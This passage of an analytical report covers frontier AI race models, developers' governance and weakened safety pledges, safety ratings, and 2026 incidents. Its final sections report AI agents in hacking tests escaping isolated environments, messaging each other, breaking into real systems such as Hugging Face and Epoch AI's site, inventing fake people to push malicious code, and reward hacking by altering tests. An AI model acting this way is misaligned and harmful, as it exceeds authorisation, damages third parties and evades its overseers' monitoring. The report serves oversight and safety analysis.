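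This result differs from the Oxford finding that information adds to the danger because the models differ in whether a developer can respond to its rival's restraint. In the Oxford model, everyone chooses only once, so a team can learn how close its rival is but can't respond to its restraint. In the model with hidden capabilities, a firm can reward restraint and punish racing, but only if it can see what its rival is doing.

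### Three developers and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three developers during a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

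The developers hurry for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a head start improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of the 33% it would win with no lead. Second, a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

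Delay reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability. Developers following a common rule that served their joint interests would accept another month of delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience for profits, 0.5 from the losses it ignores, and 7.5 from the contest.

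In the model, racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they use 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. That nearly halts capability research, and developers finish within six years only because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

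Gan then has one developer slow down on its own and calculates how the other two respond.

| Research share of the one careful developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if only one slows | Chance if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

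One developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, a large fall but less than a third of what the rule achieves. Most of the fall comes from the danger that the careful developer no longer creates. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or 0.46 for each of the three developers. If one developer's share fell almost to zero and its rivals changed nothing, the chance would be about 61%. The careful developer's own restraint therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and its rivals' response for the other 4. In the Oxford model with two teams, by contrast, the rival's response accounted for most of the improvement.

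The rivals could also respond in the opposite way. When one developer slows, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down too. But an extra month's lead may now improve their odds by more, which would encourage them to speed up. Gan shows that for small changes, three equally matched developers slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the value each has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that value.

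The inputs are assumptions, not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers would choose that share. The 69 months follows from these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller benefit than in the main example. The contest also matters less, accounting for an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% there.

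The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers safety audits but not speed. It leaves each developer free to choose its research share, so it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still help by making developers do more safety work. In Gan's model, if all three developers spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would race harder. The same safety share under the common rule would cut it to 4%. Gan doesn't model what auditors do, so these results don't show how well the accord's audits would work.

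Sharing research is the alternative to a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by loss of control, so the result doesn't account for harm people might cause with published findings.

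### Why the models disagree about one developer's restraint

The models make different assumptions about whose conduct creates the danger and about what rivals gain when one developer slows down.

| Model | Whose conduct creates the danger | What happens when one developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | A single rival takes many more precautions; two rivals carry on almost as before |
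| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | That of the firm that reaches AGI first | Rivals slow down if the commitment is convincing |
| Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | The more advanced firm's | The rival may slow down too, or keep racing and catch up |
| Gan | Every developer's | The careful developer's part of the danger nearly disappears; rivals slow a little |

If every developer adds to the danger, a careful one always removes its own part. But if only the most advanced system is dangerous, a developer that slows down and lets a reckless rival overtake it may not reduce the danger at all. Which case applies probably depends on the kind of harm. Every careless developer adds to the danger of misuse, as the example of biological weapons showed, whereas loss of control may depend more on the most capable systems.

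The rivals' response depends on what they are competing for. In the two-team example, the racer needs only a small advantage to beat a careful opponent and can use the rest of its advantage to improve safety. In Gan's model, when one of the three developers slows down, the other two still have to beat each other. This resembles the example in which a careful team joined two racers. With five or six frontier developers, a careful one is more likely to face several rivals than one.

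### What the models leave out

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh and Gan, developers differ in luck, head starts or choices, but are equally good at safety work. Two real companies could spend the same amount on precautions and get very different results. A careful developer might also attract better researchers, as Karnofsky argues, or lose them to companies that move faster.

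A careful developer in these three models also cannot teach its rivals how to build safer systems, except insofar as publishing everything would teach them. The models therefore leave out the influence on rivals that Karnofsky values most, and can show only whether a careful developer's own restraint reduces the danger. If rivals could easily copy its safeguards, joining the race could lower the risk even in the example where a careful newcomer achieved nothing.

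The models simplify verification. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees what its rival has done after a delay, but what it sees is always true. A real auditor could miss a dangerous system or a secret project. The calculations for a careful team also assume that rivals know it will never cut corners, although nobody outside a company can be sure of that.

Reputation could make caution more profitable than it is in the models. A bank might pay more for an AI system from a developer with a good safety record, but Gan leaves customer income out of the developers' calculations. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, trust affects whether firms stop, but they start with a given level of trust and can't earn more by keeping promises for years.

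Courts could also change the incentives by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which would make cutting corners more expensive. Competition law could make restraint harder, because rival companies that agree to slow down may break it, a difficulty Gan raises about the common rule. A developer acting alone avoids that problem, but no contract or regulator holds it to its commitment. The models treat its restraint as fixed, but a real company can change its mind when a rival gets ahead or investors object.

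## Whether developers' governance and promises have held under pressure

By June 2026, four of the five main frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These pledges were their most demanding promise. The most informative cases are those in which staff, investors, rivals or a government gave a developer a reason to break a promise, because promises are easy to keep otherwise.

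### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought this would keep their work free of the profit motive. When they later needed investors' money, they created a for-profit subsidiary. As safeguards, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and a cap limited what investors and employees could earn, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. OpenAI never fully disclosed the size of the cap.

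OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Investors had no vote, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Altman's dismissal and return don't show whether OpenAI would have been safer without him, because the board never publicly gave a specific safety problem as its reason for dismissing him. But directors can clearly have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out if the staff would rather follow him elsewhere. Many employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, so the profit motive may have influenced the outcome despite its cap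 on returns.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. Its leaders said this was necessary to raise more money. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on separate charitable projects. In an open letter called "Not For Private Gain", critics argued that the plan was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control after all.

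OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 kept part of the original promise. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety throughout the company. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set level. But ordinary shares replaced the capped ones, so investors' returns are no longer limited. The nonprofit probably kept control because critics could ask two state officials to protect a charity, which they could not do with a developer that began as an ordinary company.

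Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued the company. He accused Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to Fortune (2026).

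The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal. A lawsuit by a former donor is also a slow way to enforce such a promise, since this one reached a verdict nearly seven months after the restructuring.

### Anthropic's trust

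Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its five members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, which must notify them of actions that could significantly change its structure or business.

Under the rules that the Future of Life Institute described in July 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust by changing the arrangement, and the majority required grew as the trust gained power over the board. If the same rule still applies after the stock-market listing and all votes count together, nobody can change the trust without the co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. The co-founders would need only some of the other votes, such as about a third of them if the threshold were two-thirds. The trust would therefore protect Anthropic's mission much better against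 outside investors than against the co-founders.

The trust hasn't publicly faced a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023. If the directors it elects ever dismissed Amodei, they could run into the same difficulty as OpenAI's board, because the staff could leave with him.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, which Anthropic had promised to keep out of mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although no law or outside body required it to, and lost the contract.

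Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The promise Anthropic was defending was therefore what remained of a broader restriction.

Anthropic also can't easily check whether a military customer respects its limits. During the American campaign against Iran, one attack reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a person who approves a target from a list may have relied on an AI system for everything that mattered, and Amodei couldn't rule that out without knowing how the military used the system.

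### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors are doing. Anthropic also separated the measures it plans to take from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and turned some firm commitments into public goals.

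Under the new policy, Anthropic can defend a decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger rivals already create (a "marginal risk analysis"). For example, if a rival already sells a model that gives dangerous advice about viruses, Anthropic could argue that releasing a similar model would hardly change how easily a terrorist could get such advice. That may be true of each release separately, but if every developer reasons this way, the number of dangerous models can keep growing.

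Anthropic made the change mainly because it feared leaving AI development to less cautious rivals. Gan's model only partly supports this reasoning, because one developer's restraint still reduced the danger, though much less than a common rule did.

The policy also adds some checks. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its systems are safe. The board and the trust must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a marginal risk analysis plays a major role. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make other decisions and then inform the board and the trust.

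One of the experts who graded companies for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute quoted another panel member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Russell's description goes further than the text of Anthropic's policy, which lets the company take rivals into account but doesn't commit it to releasing anything.

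Other developers have also made their promises conditional, which is a more basic problem. OpenAI, for example, can adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. If each developer may relax its safeguards once the others have relaxed theirs, they can all do so without breaking a promise. These conditions would be less of a problem if an outside body decided when developers could invoke them.

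### Who can stop a release

The developers' safety frameworks differ in who can approve a model's release and who can overrule that decision. The table covers the frameworks in force in June 2026.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk |
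| OpenAI | The company's leaders, who can reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | Nobody named; the board oversees compliance |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Of the five, only OpenAI explicitly gives a body above its managers a general power to reverse a release. Directors at the other companies can usually still replace a chief executive who ignores them. But an employee who discovers a serious fault the night before a release needs to know whom to call, and xAI's framework wouldn't help them find out.

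Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who approves its response to a dangerous capability. Version 2.0 named several councils that could review and approve the response, while version 3.1, from April 2026, refers only to governance functions. The newer version covers more dangers, including manipulation of users and models that pursue unintended goals, but one of the index's reviewers judged that DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

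Meta also replaced its framework in April 2026. The company now promises to publish a report on the risks and safeguards of each frontier model it releases, and it has added provisions on loss of control. But reviewers concluded that Meta had retreated from its pause commitments, narrowed the range of risks it considers and not disclosed its danger thresholds.

xAI's framework dates from August 2025. In it, the company argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh risks that a test has identified, so a bad result need not stop a release. xAI has also given up a legal commitment. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, with a duty to consider society as well as its owners, and dropped that status in May 2024. It was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, including in a suit against OpenAI. Musk was therefore attacking OpenAI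 for abandoning its public mission after his own company had quietly ended its formal one.

### What the ratings measure

The AI Safety Index is one of the most detailed attempts to compare developers. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. These are the results for the five main developers.

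| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

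The same three companies held the top three places in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Below them, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is large, but the leaders are almost level on existential safety, where none earned more than a D+. Reviewers gave them some credit for research but found that none had an explicit strategy for keeping far more capable systems under control.

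Much of the index measures what companies have written down, since grades for safety frameworks, governance and information sharing depend mostly on published policies, legal structures and disclosures. When the letter grades are converted to points, these three areas account for about three-quarters of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and slightly more than half of its lead over xAI. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks, meaning standard tests of how models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model works in practice.

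Written policies still matter, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with what it promised. The index does this for whistleblowing. Meta's policy scores 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, but reviewers lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. However, the researchers who compile the index usually can't verify what companies tell them, so they have to assume that official reports are true. They also have little information on, for example, how well a company protects its models from theft.

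The institute also has a stake in the results, because it campaigns for stricter regulation. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not in 2026. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could do badly on both and still have safe models. Several reviewers also lead or advise organisations that work on AI policy, so they have relevant expertise but also existing views.

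The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The report also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. A difference of two points is probably meaningful, but a few tenths of a point is a poor reason to choose one developer over another.

A newer rating, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests models' behaviour on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two leading models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8%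 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google DeepMind did worse than xAI on that test, despite being far ahead in the index. But two other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Differences between one company's models can therefore be as large as differences between companies. Customers can't tell from a good governance grade which model to trust with a task, and a low rate of cheating doesn't show what the company would do if a profitable model turned out to be dangerous.

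### Pacing the frontier

Developers who say they can't slow down alone can try to coordinate a slowdown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute observed that all of these statements were heavily conditional. A pause would begin only if several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

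More than 1,300 employees asked for something more definite in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the theme in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Musk's post included no commitment for xAI. The first step is the easiest, because a company can take it without falling behind its rivals. It could still help with the second step if the evaluators can report what they see.

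By early December, OpenAI had announced that it would let evaluators in. The arrangement may fall short of what Amodei proposed, since the newsletter writer Zvi called the evaluators only "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* and described the arrangement as "at least some form of embedded evaluators" in *AI #197*. OpenAI had also published a measure of how well its basic models predict text, and suggested that it could help others follow the speed of progress. Amodei had published a second essay on what he wanted from legislation, along with further steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

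Neither company had announced an agreement to slow down, and both had released new flagship models in the meantime. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents with its own agents. Competition law may discourage a private agreement on speed, but it doesn't explain why neither company has said what would make it pause.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Others at the meeting, including Microsoft's chief executive, didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

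The accord fits on one page and asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

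The accord would change some companies more than others. Anthropic had already promised an outside review, and OpenAI already had a board committee for safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described no audit of their safety frameworks in the documents reviewed for the index, so an external auditor would be a bigger change for them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. It also has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who will know that they could lose the contract if their report is unfavourable. Banks and other listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors have to follow accounting rules that their clients didn't write.

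According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal policy and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That deadline falls around the beginning of February 2027.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same day. The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. There will be little evidence of whether the accord makes anyone safer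 until the auditors publish something, or a company acts on a finding even though doing so costs it money.

### Laws that bind every developer

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. Some binding rules do exist. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it.

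The table compares their main provisions on how a developer governs itself, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute.

| Requirement | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing risks and safeguards before a release | The developer must describe its approach | The developer must describe its approach | The developer must describe its approach | The developer must base the decision on whether the risks are acceptable |
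| Internal governance | The developer must describe its approach | The developer must describe its approach | The developer must describe its approach | Clear responsibilities and an oversight body |
| Independent audit | None listed | None listed | Every year | External auditors where appropriate |
| Protection for staff who report grave dangers | Yes | None listed | Yes | Encourages a policy against retaliation |

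All three state laws rely on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. They make it harder for a company to ignore its published promises, but a developer that wants to release a riskier model can first revise its framework and then comply with the new version. Illinois adds an annual audit, but the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, which include following that framework.

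The European code is stricter because developers who sign it agree to decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed, and to give regulators a detailed report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act in some other way. The developer first judges which risks are acceptable, though European officials can question that judgement.

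The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power. The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

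These laws already seem to have affected what developers publish. Frameworks became fuller as the deadlines approached, though their pause pledges became weaker. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does not.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws. One was still a discussion draft,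 and none had passed.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order didn't depend on what Anthropic's rivals were doing, unlike the company's own promise to consider a pause. But export powers exist to protect national security, so they give developers no published safety standard to meet, and a later administration could choose not to use them.

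## What incidents and tests show about differences between developers

A developer's written rules make people safer only if its systems behave better because of them. In 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without authorisation. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and, by one account, Google. Most of these cases happened during security tests, in which testers give a model a hacking challenge to find out what it could do for a criminal. The tests usually run on a closed practice network, often with the model's normal safeguards switched off.

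### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test questions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also reached four other, unnamed services. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

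The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day. But a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and going online as early as late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

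OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The systems belonged to three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. In the worst case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

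Meta's case came out through the press. On 5 August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, cites the case alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

The Google case differs from the others because an outside company, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents. It wanted to see what they would do with an impossible task, so it asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Epoch AI noticed and opened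 a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it counted 487 messages and 36,411 requests to an address it had set up as a test. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

| Case | What happened | Who found it | How long disclosure took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents left a closed test and broke into Hugging Face and other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI made the connection, 10 days after the break-in began | OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test systems better, extended its monitoring and wrote clearer rules for stopping a run |
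| Anthropic's three incidents | Claude entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 6 days after discovery, about 3 months after the earliest incident | Anthropic stopped its security tests, then promised more monitoring and stricter checks on contractors |
| OpenAI model in a contractor's test | A model broke into a real website and used credentials it found | The contractor, Irregular | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing |
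| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | Agents targeted real people and organisations | AISI | About a week | AISI began to restrict internet access and add live monitoring |
| Meta | A model hacked another company during testing | Unclear | Press report on 5 August | Unclear |
| Google model at Trajectory Labs | Agents probed Epoch AI's website | Epoch AI | 27 days until press coverage | Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents found their way back to the real one |

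OpenAI and Anthropic both published within a week of learning what their models had done, but they took far longer to find out. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alarm that led to a full investigation. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. On this evidence, neither company, whatever its reputation, was watching its tests closely enough.

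Anthropic argues that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a closed environment, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic had also told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's own account supports the contrast. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but carried on.

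Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't, and the harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

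OpenAI's agents also behaved differently from one another. Some read the messages from the group attacking Hugging Face, called the activity unethical and refused to join. If copies of one company's models can respond this differently to the same situation, a single incident is a poor guide to how that company's models usually behave.

### Causes the developers share

All three of Anthropic's original incidents, and the break-in that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August, happened in tests that involved Irregular, a security company that builds practice networks. In each case the testers had told the model it was offline, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the internet. In one of Anthropic's challenges and one of OpenAI's, the invented target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

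Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers in the same test environment. Centers (2026) says in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that Irregular was also testing models for Meta, and criticises Irregular for not revealing how bad the problem was. Because rival developers had hired the same contractor, one set of mistakes could affect several of them at once.

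These tests come closer than any other 2026 incident to a fair comparison, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic encountered the same kind of mistake and responded in much the same way. But OpenAI didn't publish how many runs its model had completed without trouble. The cases show that both companies' models could fail in this situation, but not which would fail more often.

These cases also involved impossible or seemingly impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 challenges in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the challenges that agents discussed on their improvised message board. In AISI's test, a faulty prompt in some runs suggested that no permitted solution existed, and Trajectory Labs set an impossible task on purpose. Agents told to succeed kept looking for other methods, some of which took them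 into other people's systems.

The missing safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI ran the same test on a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that its tendency to attack its surroundings could fall more than a hundredfold. A change in set-up can therefore make a bigger difference than most people would expect from a change of developer.

AISI's own accident counts against the view that competition between companies is to blame. The institute is a public body that sells no models and isn't competing with the companies, but it made much the same mistake as they did. It gave capable agents an open internet connection because that had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Competition may still explain why those capabilities advance so fast.

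### The UK institute's July test

According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, seven models from several developers made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions over nine attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one attempt.

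| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

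The gap between 9 in 43 runs and 1 in 35 is weak evidence that Anthropic, which came first in the AI Safety Index, makes the worst-behaved models, because the runs weren't independent. If they had been, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 50. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that another developer's agent had left in public. The nine runs may therefore reflect one agent's misbehavior and its effect on later runs rather than nine separate decisions to misbehave.

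The clean record of the other five models is even weaker evidence, since they had fewer than nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would still complete nine runs without an incident 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling such a model from one that misbehaves in 5% of runs, testers would need about 430 independent runs of each.

Differences in ability also distort the count. An agent has to be quite skilled to open accounts, write convincing messages and prepare harmful code, so a weaker model may look better behaved because it gets stuck earlier. The test conditions also make the results hard to apply to customers. The filters were off, and they might have stopped some of these actions at the first step. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online, which Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, lists as one of five possible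 contributing factors.

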